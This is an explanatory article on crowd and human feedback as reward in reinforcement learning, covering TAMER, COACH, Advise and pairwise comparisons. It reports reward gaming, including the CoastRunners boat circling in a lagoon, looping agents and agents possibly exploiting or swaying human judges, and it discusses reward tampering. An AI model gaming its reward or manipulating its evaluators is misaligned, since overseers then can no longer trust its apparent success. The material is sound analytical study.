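# Crowd judgements as the reward signal in reinforcement learning

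## Rewards from the environment and rewards from people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. In the games that made the field's reputation, including backgammon, Go and the Atari video games, software computed the reward from the score or the result, and nobody had to judge each move. Such a reward is environment-defined, meaning that a program, a rule or a measured outcome determines it.

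Rewards can also come from people. A developer can ask many people what they think of the agent's behaviour and compute a crowd reward from their answers. Each person whose rating, vote, comparison or reaction is used to compute it is a judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites methods from as early as 2001 that learned directly from human rewards, and credits two groups, working independently in 2011, with the idea of learning from preferences between behaviours. The name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, came later, and became widely known through the method's use in training language models.

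### The reinforcement learning loop

A household robot, for example, might have to clear toys off a living-room floor. At each time step t, the robot receives the state Sₜ, a description of its situation that might include the positions of the toys and its battery charge. It then selects an action Aₜ, such as driving forward or closing its gripper. One step later, it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁, and the cycle repeats.

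Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the formal version of the loop between agent and environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A single function, p(s′, r | s, a), fully describes the environment's behaviour by giving the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is the probability that it chooses action a in state s, and the agent learns by changing this policy.

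The agent does not simply go for the largest next reward. It tries to maximise the expected value of the discounted return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much a later reward is worth now. Suppose a scale under the toy box gives the robot one point for each toy that lands in the box. The robot could carry the nearest toy over in the first step, for rewards of 1, 0 and 0 over three steps. Or it could spend two steps gathering three toys and drop them in on the third, for rewards of 0, 0 and 3. With γ at 0.9, the first plan has a return of 1 and the second a return of 0.81 × 3, or 2.43. With γ at 0.5, the second plan's return falls to 0.75, so the first plan is better.

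Without the scale, the reward could come from fifty viewers who watch the robot by video and each press a button for good or bad after every step. If 38 press good and 12 press bad, the developer has to turn the fifty presses into one number. The share of good votes gives 0.76. Good votes minus bad votes, divided by fifty, gives 0.52, and a plain majority gives 1. Any such procedure is called an aggregation rule. The formula for the return applies to the resulting number exactly as before.

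### Where the agent ends and the environment begins

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors, linkages and sensors. The computation of reward also belongs to the environment, even when it runs on a chip inside the robot, because it defines the task. An agent that could rewrite its reward at will could set it to the maximum without doing the task. The agent may still know exactly how its reward is computed and find the problem hard, much as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube turns without being able to solve one.

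Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the part of the environment that issues reward the critic, and notes that reinforcement learning theory takes the reward signal as given. A well-posed problem needs a bounded function that assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action, but the theory doesn't specify where the numbers come from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call the theory and its algorithms "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", apart from requiring that rewards be bounded. They consider this a strength because it makes the framework general, and a weakness because it postpones the question of what makes a reward function good.

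By that standard, a crowd can be part of the environment, just as a scale can. The textbook's examples include a can-collecting robot that might lose reward "when somebody yells at it". Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also say that people can be part of the agent's environment, but they distinguish measuring a consequence from judging in advance. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good is measuring a consequence of the agent's recipe, while an expert who reads the recipe and approves it is judging in advance. In the case of the tidying robot, the family that lives in the room corresponds to the cake-eater, and the fifty video viewers correspond to the expert. Silver and Sutton argue that judgement in advance limits performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. This is an argument and not an experimental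 result, but it is a reason to ask what a judge was able to see.

If the crowd is treated as part of the environment, an MDP requires its rewards to depend only on the current state and action, but viewers also remember what the robot did an hour ago. Formally, this can be fixed by including the viewers' memories, expectations and boredom in the state, since the Markov property requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects the future. However, the robot's cameras record none of these, so what looks to the agent like the same state and action will bring different rewards.

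### What changes when people do the scoring

The formal equivalence therefore leaves a good many practical differences, which the toy-clearing robot makes fairly concrete.

| Property | Scale under the toy box | Fifty viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | A programmer wrote it and can read it | Nobody has written it down; the developer has to ask |
| Change over time | None, unless someone edits the rule or the hardware drifts | Judges tire, shift their standards, join and leave |
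| Agent's past behaviour | Irrelevant, unless the rule includes it | The same step can earn praise or blame |
| Cost of one score | Close to nothing | Some seconds of attention from every judge |
| Delay | Immediate once the toy lands | Reaction time at least, and longer if clips wait in a queue |
| Influence on the scorer | Loopholes in the rule, or physical tampering | Also anything that sways the viewers' opinion |

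A programmer can run the scale's rule on any state and action, including ones the robot has never met. With the viewers, the developer learns what they think of a behaviour by showing it to them, and has to guess about the rest. (The agent usually starts out ignorant of both rules.)

The least obvious of these differences is that people's rewards depend on the learner's past behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The workers were told beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and they scored every step on a slider from −50 for punishment to 50 for praise. The dog followed a script. In the first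 two runs its behaviour matched its description. In the third it always took the "alright" route, a detour that avoids the green squares, so all the workers scored an identical first step and only the dog's history differed. The median score for that step was 24 after a bad history, −23.5 after an alright one and −18 after a good one.

So the feedback changed sign. Only the group with the bad dog differed significantly from the other two, so the experiment supports a reward for improvement but provides little evidence about finer differences in expectation. It also used a single small task, and each worker judged alone. Still, the result is enough to undermine the assumption that a person's score is a fixed function of state and action. A viewer who has repeatedly watched the robot run over toys may well praise a half-cleared floor that would annoy someone used to a clear one.

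Trainers also give less feedback as the agent learns, according to earlier observations cited by MacGlashan and colleagues. They may have come to expect good behaviour, or they may be tired; the earlier work does not settle which. How much this matters depends on how the agent interprets missing feedback. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a 2011 method in which a trainer gave rewards of +0.5 or −0.5, and no feedback counted as 0. The method learned useful policies while the feedback was consistent, but the policies got worse when it was not. Under such a rule, if a trainer stops praising a robot that has mastered its job, the reward for doing the job properly falls from +0.5 to 0.

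Rewards from people take human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues paid contractors to compare pairs of short video clips of an agent, and each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds on average. At 4 seconds each, 700 comparisons would take one person about 47 minutes. If fifty people had to answer each of the 700, the total would be nearly 39 hours. Having people score everything the agent does would take much longer, because the systems the group had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. This is the main reason for using a reward model, which learns from a limited number of human judgements to predict what people would say about new behaviour. With it, Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

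Environment-defined reward can also come late. A chess program may receive no reward until the game ends, but that delay is part of the task. A human judge adds a further delay by taking time to react, which can attach the reward to the wrong action. MacGlashan and colleagues put human reaction time at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and the robot they trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds. The robot would therefore make between 6 and 24 decisions before the trainer's feedback arrived, so their algorithm has to credit the feedback to an action several steps earlier.

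An agent can exploit a badly written reward rule, but it cannot persuade a measuring instrument such as a scale. When people judge the agent, its actions may change what they believe and how they vote.

### Goals that are easier to recognise than to program

Researchers use crowd judgements despite these drawbacks largely because many goals have no direct measure of success. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what reward function would suit a household robot or a car in busy city traffic. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear which function. People can sometimes demonstrate the behaviour for the agent to copy, but not when the agent has a body that no human can operate well, such as one with many joints and an unfamiliar shape.

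The best-known result in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. To write a reward formula for a backflip, a programmer would have to define, in terms of joint angles and velocities, how much rotation makes a flip, what counts as a landing, and how the robot should recover for the next attempt. A human judge only has to watch two clips of one or two seconds and pick the one that is more like a backflip. After 900 such choices, made in less than an hour, Hopper performed backflips consistently, landing upright and repeating the move. The evidence of success is video, since there was no true score for backflips to check against. The result shows that human judgement can provide the reward when there is no formula, but it is not yet evidence about crowds, because the judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what they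 wanted.

The group also tested the agent on tasks that did have a score, which they hid from it. On simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward. On one of these tasks, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, the agent did markedly better with human judges than with artificial judges that followed the programmed score, apparently because the people had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. On the Atari game Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback. The researchers suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge. How easily people can recognise good behaviour therefore depends on the behaviour and how it is shown to them.

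### A programmed score that went wrong

Even when a score exists, it may be the wrong one to use as reward. The most cited documented case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers used the points as reward, assuming they would reflect the aim.

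The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It turned in a wide circle, timed to hit each target as it reappeared, and never needed to finish the course. Along the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players. In reinforcement learning terms, this was not a malfunction, because the agent maximised the reward it received.

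DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way because the real goal comes too late or too rarely to learn from. Shaping is safe if it is potential-based, meaning that each state has a potential and the bonus for a move is the new state's potential minus the old state's. Ignoring discounting, the bonuses over a round trip then add up to zero. The targets in the lagoon gave points on every lap, so circling became the best policy. The toy box has the same weakness. If the scale gives a point each time a toy lands, a robot can tip the box out and start again.

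OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling, though its post reports no test of this. The guess is plausible, since anyone watching would see that the boat was not racing. More generally, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as an advantage of RLHF that it can reduce this kind of exploitation compared with hand-written proxies for the goal. But Kaufmann and colleagues note the worry that an agent may also learn to exploit errors in people's judgement. For example, a boat that merely looked as if it were racing might satisfy an inattentive viewer.

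For language models, reward defined by the environment is called verifiable reward. A program checks the output, for example by running a software test or comparing an answer with a known one. The mathematics program AlphaProof learned from a similar signal, provided by a formal proof system. According to Silver and Sutton, it generated a hundred million proofs this way.

### From judgements to a policy

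Between fifty opinions about a living-room floor and a robot that behaves differently lie up to four steps.

1. Collect judgements. Judges see some of the agent's behaviour and rate it, vote on it, compare it with other behaviour, or simply react.
2. Aggregate them. An aggregation rule turns the judgements of many people into one number or ranking.
3. Fit a reward model, if there are too few judgements to cover all of the training.
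4. Train the policy to maximise the resulting reward.

Descriptions of RLHF often omit the step of combining feedback from several people. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for instance, describes three steps (feedback, reward model, policy) and starts from a single human whose desires fit a single reward function. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) object that most methods treat feedback as if it came from one person even when many people gave it. In their scheme, several users label each pair of behaviours, and an aggregation rule merges the labels before the reward model learns from them. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that when feedback is simply good or bad, methods from the older literature on combining several annotators' labels can remove some of the noise.

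The reward model still has to combine the viewers' judgements when each clip goes to just one of the fifty. A split of 38 to 12 then reaches the model as scattered contradictions between similar clips, which look the same as carelessness. The usual reason for showing each clip to only one viewer is money, since asking fifty people about one clip costs as much as asking one person about fifty clips.

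The third step is optional. The 2011 method with rewards of +0.5 and −0.5 passed the trainer's signals directly to the learning algorithm, which is feasible when a person can watch all of a short training run. The reward can also come partly from the environment. Silver and Sutton sketch a system, still only a proposal, in which a user asks to get fitter and the reward combines heart rate, sleep and step counts. The user's reported satisfaction adjusts how the system combines these measurements, so a small amount of human judgement can guide a large amount of reward from the environment.

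Developers often repeat the four steps, because a changed policy produces behaviour that the judges have never seen. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training helps prevent this, but it also keeps changing the reward model, so the policy has to adapt to a changing reward as it learns.

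## Turning human judgements into reward

A viewer who presses "good" as the tidying robot turns towards a toy could be judging the turn and everything it will lead to, saying that the turn was better than they had come to expect, or saying only that turning was the right choice. Researchers have built a training method on each of these readings, and the same presses can produce different behaviour depending on which method the developer picks. Another approach is to ask the viewer which of two clips is better instead of asking for scores.

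### TAMER: a score as a full verdict

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, proposed a method in which the agent learns to predict a trainer's scores and then takes whichever action has the highest predicted score. The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. If Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted score for action a in state s, the agent chooses

a = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

where argmax picks out the action that makes the expression largest. Nothing in the formula adds up later rewards, so TAMER amounts to reinforcement learning with a discount rate of 0. The justification is that a person who praises a turn has already considered where it leads. An agent that added expected future praise on top would count the same consequences twice.

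Each press of a key sets off the following steps.

1. The program shares the press out among the agent's recent actions, because people take time to react. An action's share is the probability that the trainer was responding to it. If the probabilities for the last three actions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a press worth +1 adds those amounts to the three actions' labels.
2. The program corrects its predictions in proportion to their error. In the simplest case, with one stored number for each state and action and a step size of 0.2, a prediction of 0.5 and a label of 1 give a new prediction of 0.6.
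3. The agent chooses its next action from the corrected predictions.

This turns reinforcement learning into ordinary prediction from labelled examples, a much easier problem. In Tetris, Knox and Stone's agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) tested TAMER on a version of Super Mario Bros. The TAMER agent reached 120 points within 12 games, while an agent that learned from the game's own score with a standard algorithm took about 500 games. A more elaborate version of the standard algorithm needed only about 50, and after 300 games it reached 149 points, close to the maximum. TAMER learned faster but did not find the best policy. One of the researchers did the training in this comparison, so it is a poor guide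 to how ordinary viewers would do.

TAMER captures the trainer's idea of how to behave at each step, but it cannot represent a more general goal. If somebody puts a chair in the robot's usual path to the toy box, an agent that had reaching the box as its goal could plan a way round. A TAMER agent has only predicted scores for individual moves, so the trainer may have to teach it the detour.

### Positive circuits

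Maximising the discounted sum of the predicted scores, as with any other reward, can reward a robot for never finishing its task. Suppose a judge gives +1 for each step of progress, and the robot needs three steps to carry the last toy to the box, which ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the robot can instead circle the sofa, and the judge scores every step +1 because it always looks like progress, looping forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the robot should never finish.

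A loop can add up to a large reward without earning praise at every step. A robot that repeatedly steps towards the box for +1 and back for 0 still collects about 5.26. The judge can prevent this by scoring each backward step −1, which cuts the total to about 0.53. A very large reward for the last step also works, but it has to be greater than 10 to outweigh the sofa loop. At a discount rate of 0.99 it has to be greater than 100, and at a discount rate of 1 no finite reward is large enough.

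Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. It depends on people giving more praise than blame, which they generally do. In Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, 45 of 46 trainers from two earlier experiments gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight people whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game.

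Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to the scores of each of 19 trainers who had taught a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley, then trained new agents on each model at different discount rates. At a discount rate of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. With every model, agents earned more predicted human reward at a discount rate of 1 than at 0, so they were succeeding by the measure they had been given.

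These trainers had taught a TAMER agent, and they might have given different scores if they had watched an agent that looked ahead. Knox and Stone therefore had Mechanical Turk workers train agents in real time in a small maze, at five discount rates. Success fell steadily as the rate rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was clear (p = 0.0006), but with only 7 to 10 people in each group, the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. Some trainers did adapt. Most of those whose agents had discount rates of 0.99 or 1 punished more than they rewarded, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.

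The problem also depends on the task ending. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) repeated the maze experiment but sent the agent back to the start when it reached the goal, and later scores still counted towards its return. Finishing no longer meant giving up future praise, and performance was generally high at every discount rate below 1. At 0.99, the agents also learned something about where the goal was, not just which steps to take. This worked in a maze of 30 squares, where the program could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that mostly updated squares near the agent, as large problems usually require, performance fell again, apparently because of the excess of praise.

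### COACH: a score as a comparison with what the judge expected

TAMER assumes that the same action in the same state deserves the same score throughout training. The virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues had shown that this is false, since workers praised a detour after a bad history and punished it after a better one. Their method, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), treats the score as an advantage, which is a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

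A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from state s onward. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

Suppose the dog's three routes are worth 0 (across the green squares), 6 (the detour) and 10 (the shortest clean path). If the dog nearly always crosses the green squares, V is about 0 and the detour's advantage is +6. Once the dog nearly always takes the best path, V is about 10 and the detour's advantage is −4. The best path's advantage shrinks to 0 as the dog adopts it, which matches the common observation that trainers gradually stop praising good behaviour.

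COACH skips the reward model and changes the policy directly. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, f for the trainer's score and α for the step size, the update is

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make action a more likely. A positive score makes the action more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and silence (f = 0) changes nothing. If the scores are advantages, the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

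The main practical benefit of COACH is that any praise, however faint, strengthens the action. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still near a ball, with a burst of many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once, and it drove forward, because a single press was a weaker score than the earlier burst and lowered the prediction for staying. COACH also learned all five behaviours in the study, in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned three. But one of the researchers was the only trainer and deliberately tapered the praise in the way COACH assumes, so the comparison favours COACH.

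It is less certain that ordinary people's scores are advantages. If they were, a dog that had always taken the detour and took it again should have received a score near 0, and a dog that had slipped from the best path should have received the lowest score. But the workers punished both dogs, and the unchanged one slightly more. The change of sign fits the theory, but this result does not, and it suggests that the workers were also judging the dog against the instructions. An advantage is relative to one policy at one time, so a developer cannot reuse old scores after the agent has changed. In a crowd, judges who have seen different parts of the training will also score against different baselines.

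### Advise: a score as evidence

The third reading does not give the score any size at all. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, interpret each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about whether the action was the best one. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that a judge knows the best action but that the label comes through correctly only with probability C, the consistency. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

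C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With a consistency of 0.7 and two more "right" than "wrong" votes, the formula gives 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so votes of 2 to 0 and 12 to 10 give the same answer. At a consistency of 0.5, the labels are no better than chance, and the formula gives 0.5 regardless of how many there are.

With a crowd, the formula quickly produces extreme odds. The fifty viewers from the earlier example, who split 38 to 12, have a difference of 26. At a consistency of 0.7, that gives odds of more than three billion to one that the action was right. These odds are correct if the viewers make their mistakes independently, but if the 38 all misread the same awkward camera angle, their judgements are closer to one independent judgement than to 38. The formula also assumes that every judge is equally consistent. Methods that estimate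 each judge's reliability separately belong with the rules for combining judges.

Advise also assumes that each state has exactly one best action. This assumption fails when a robot stands between two equally good toys, and votes for one toy then count as evidence against the other. Griffith and colleagues avoided such ties in their experiments by subtracting 10 points from the environment's reward for all but one of the equally good actions.

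The researchers tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. With perfect labels after every action, Advise improved the total reward in Pac-Man over 300 games by 77% of the maximum possible, relative to an agent without a teacher. Adding the same feedback to the game's reward improved it by 54%. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise did about as well in Pac-Man as an agent without a teacher, and adding the feedback to the reward did worse. When half the actions were labelled and 80% of the labels were correct, a rival method called action biasing did better than Advise in Pac-Man. Advise also needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8 and the researchers set the estimate to 0.55, the feedback had almost no effect.

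### Can people give consistent scores?

TAMER and COACH both use the size of the score, so they need judges whose scoring stays roughly consistent over time. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023), 90 crowdworkers scored clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half chose between good and bad, and half used a scale from 0 to 10. Everyone saw 100 clips and then, without being told, the same 100 again.

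People repeated their own answer 76.3% of the time on the two-way choice but 25.2% of the time on the 0-to-10 scale. If scores within two points of each other count as the same answer, the figure for the scale rises to 77.7%. Random answers would agree about 40% of the time under this looser rule, compared with 50% on the two-way choice. So the scale still contains information, but single-point differences are mostly noise. Yu and colleagues also measured how well the scores tracked the quantities they are assumed to represent in TAMER, COACH and policy shaping, and found no significant difference between the scale and the two-way choice.

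### Comparing clips in pairs

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people could compare clips much more consistently than score them. Their system runs three processes at once. In the first, the agent acts and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy, using the reward model's output as reward. The second takes pairs of short clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a judge. The third keeps refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The processes don't wait for each other, so the agent keeps learning while the judge decides.

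The link between comparisons and reward is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for working out scores from paired contests. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A. The model takes the probability that a judge prefers A to B to be

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the actual answers as probable as possible, by minimising

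loss = −Σ [μ(A) ln P(A over B) + μ(B) ln P(B over A)]

where the sum covers all the comparisons. If the judge chose A, then μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If the judge called the clips equally good, both are 0.5, and if the judge could not compare them, the program discards the pair.

Suppose ten judges see the same pair and seven prefer A. The loss is lowest when P(A over B) is 0.7, so the gap between the two sums is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A hundred judges who split 70 to 30 would produce the same gap. The Bradley-Terry model differs in this from Advise, where more votes with the same split mean more certainty.

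The gap therefore measures how far the judges agree, not how strongly they feel. If seven people slightly prefer A and three find it appalling, the gap is still 0.85 in favour of A. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the same vote gives a gap of about 0.96, because some of the dissent counts as error.

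Comparisons also don't determine the reward's zero point. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the judges' answers fit the new rewards equally well. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero. But the choice of zero point matters a lot in tasks that can end early, because adding a large enough constant makes every extra step worth having to the agent. This recreates the incentive behind positive circuits, even if the judges haven't overpraised anything.

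Because people judge slowly, the system has to select which pairs to show them. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different random samples of the comparisons, then asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. In the robotics experiments, 700 comparisons covered less than 50 minutes of behaviour, and the researchers estimate that using a separate reward model reduces the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly a thousand.

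### Real contractors against synthetic labels

To measure the effect of human error, Christiano and colleagues compared the contractors' judgements with synthetic ones that a program derived from the true score. The contractors had a task description of one or two sentences and knew nothing about the algorithm.

On the eight simulated robotics tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This may be because the reward model learns to reward behaviour that usually comes before a high score, which makes the reward easier to learn from.

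The seven Atari games were harder. With synthetic labels, the agents came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, but never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. On most of the games, 5,500 human comparisons did as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Human comparisons did better than synthetic ones on the driving game Enduro, where the agent trained on them also beat the algorithm learning from the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely sees any reward, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

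The human results are weaker evidence than the synthetic ones. Each human curve comes from a single training run, while the others average three or five runs, and a researcher stood in for the contractors on two of the robotics tasks. The study also did not test crowds voting on the same pair. It does support using comparisons rather than scores, at least for robotics. When the researchers gave the reward model exact scores for each clip instead of comparisons, it did much worse on those tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, neither format was consistently better.

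### Using human judgement alongside environment reward

If the tidying robot has both the scale under the toy box and the fifty viewers, the developer has to decide where to use the viewers' signal. In the table, R is the environment's reward, H is the accumulated human feedback for an action, B is a weight that rises with each piece of feedback and fades over time, and Q is the agent's estimate of long-term environment reward.

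| Method | Rule | Effect on the best policy for the environment reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Train on R + B · H | Can replace it with a different policy |
| Potential-based shaping | Train on R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Leaves it unchanged |
| Action biasing | Choose the action with the highest Q + B · H | Overrides it until B fades |
| Control sharing | With probability B (at most 1), take the action that people rate highest | Overrides it until B fades |
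| Advise | Multiply the agent's own action probabilities by those from the feedback | Overrides it wherever the feedback is the more confident of the two |

A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine human judgements with the environment's reward. It can speed up learning, as Li and colleagues report from earlier work, but the weight is hard to choose. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for dropping the last toy in the box on its third step, and the viewers' average score for graceful driving is 0.76 per step. With a weight of 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.9, driving about forever is worth 0.76 and delivering the toy is worth at least 0.81. At a discount rate of 0.99, driving about is worth 7.6, so the robot never delivers the toy. Griffith and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. The best value for one piece of feedback was 100 points in Pac-Man, but in Frogger anything above 1 could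 send the agent into an infinite loop.

Potential-based shaping avoids these loops, even when later rewards are discounted. The crowd could supply the potential, Φ, by rating how tidy the room looks, without judging the robot's actions. Suppose it rates the starting state 0 and the next state 1. With a discount rate of 0.9, the step forward earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 and the step back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. Discounting the second step turns −1 into −0.9, so the round trip earns 0 in total. If the potential is 0 wherever the task ends, the bonuses over a whole run also cancel, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state, so they don't favour one policy over another. Ordinary praise for actions does not have this structure, and Griffith and colleagues point out that infrequent or inconsistent feedback violates the condition for potential-based shaping.

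The remaining methods in the table leave the reward unchanged and instead alter how the agent chooses actions. According to Griffith and colleagues, Knox and Stone (2010) tried eight ways of adding environment reward to human training in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, and action biasing and control sharing consistently did best. Advise goes further by weighting the robot's own experience and the human votes according to the confidence of each estimate. If the robot's experience gives a left turn a probability of 0.3, and the votes give it 0.84, multiplying the two and rescaling gives 0.7. As the robot gains experience, its own estimate becomes sharper and counts for more, without anyone having to tune a weight. In a larger version of Frogger, Advise still helped, while the other methods had almost no effect at their old settings.

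Which of these is best depends on whether the environment's reward is right. If the scale under the toy box measures what the family wants, potential-based shaping is the safest way to use the viewers' judgements, since at worst they slow the robot's learning. But shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged when the reward is wrong. Viewers who supplied a potential for the boat in CoastRunners could not stop it from circling in the lagoon, because circling would still be the best policy. Steering the boat's choices directly would stop working as the viewers' influence faded. To correct the goal, viewers have to change the reward, which is one reason some researchers want to learn the goal separately from the behaviour.

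## Why reward calculation is kept apart from action selection

A developer can separate the reward from the agent's choices in three ways. With a protected reward, the program that computes the score runs where the policy cannot edit it. With a separate reward model, one component learns what people want and another learns how to achieve it. With decoupled feedback, people judge an action chosen independently of the one the agent carried out. A system can have one of these without the others. TAMER, for example, has a protected reward, but it chooses actions directly from its predictions of the trainer's scores, and the trainer judges only what the agent did.

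### Keeping the score out of the policy's reach

Reward calculation is kept apart from action selection because a policy that could edit its own reward would have no task left to learn. The reward can be separate from the policy without being part of the environment, where the textbook diagram places it. The blogger tarun360 objects to modelling it as part of the environment in *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, and names Yoav Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii as sharing the objection. The objection has some merit, since a living room contains toys but no points, and somebody has to decide that a toy in the box is worth a point.

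*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) gives a practical reason to treat reward as part of the agent's design. It separates the designer's goal from the reward the agent maximises, and shows that a reward that differs from the goal can help an agent with limited abilities. Suppose a robot gets a point for each toy it puts in a box, but plans only two steps ahead. When the box is five steps away, the robot cannot foresee the point, so rewarding it for approaching the box may get more toys into the box.

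The objection is about where rewards come from, and it doesn't weaken the case for protecting them. The policy should not be able to write to the viewers' tally, wherever the diagram puts it.

### Learning the goal apart from the behaviour

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research programme based on keeping the reward model separate from the policy. Its goal is agents that behave as their users intend on tasks that have no built-in score, such as software engineering or running a business. The reward model and the policy learn at the same time, so the user can correct the reward model when the agent finds a new, unwanted way to get reward.

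Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They say the programme is not guaranteed to succeed. They consider only one agent and one user, and leave aside whose preferences should count and how to combine them. Replacing the user with fifty viewers raises both questions again.

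One argument for the separation is the thousandfold saving in human labour that Christiano and colleagues estimated, but that saving depends on how much experience the agent needs. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) cites methods that learned the Atari game Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from people's approval of actions, with less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

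A better argument, I think it is fair to say of the programme as a whole, concerns what the judges need to know.

A viewer who judges whether the floor is clear doesn't have to work out which of the robot's actions cleared it, because the learning algorithm does that. Under TAMER or COACH, the viewer has to judge each action, and so needs a fair idea of how to do the job. Leike and colleagues argue that this requirement usually keeps an agent from becoming much better than its trainers.

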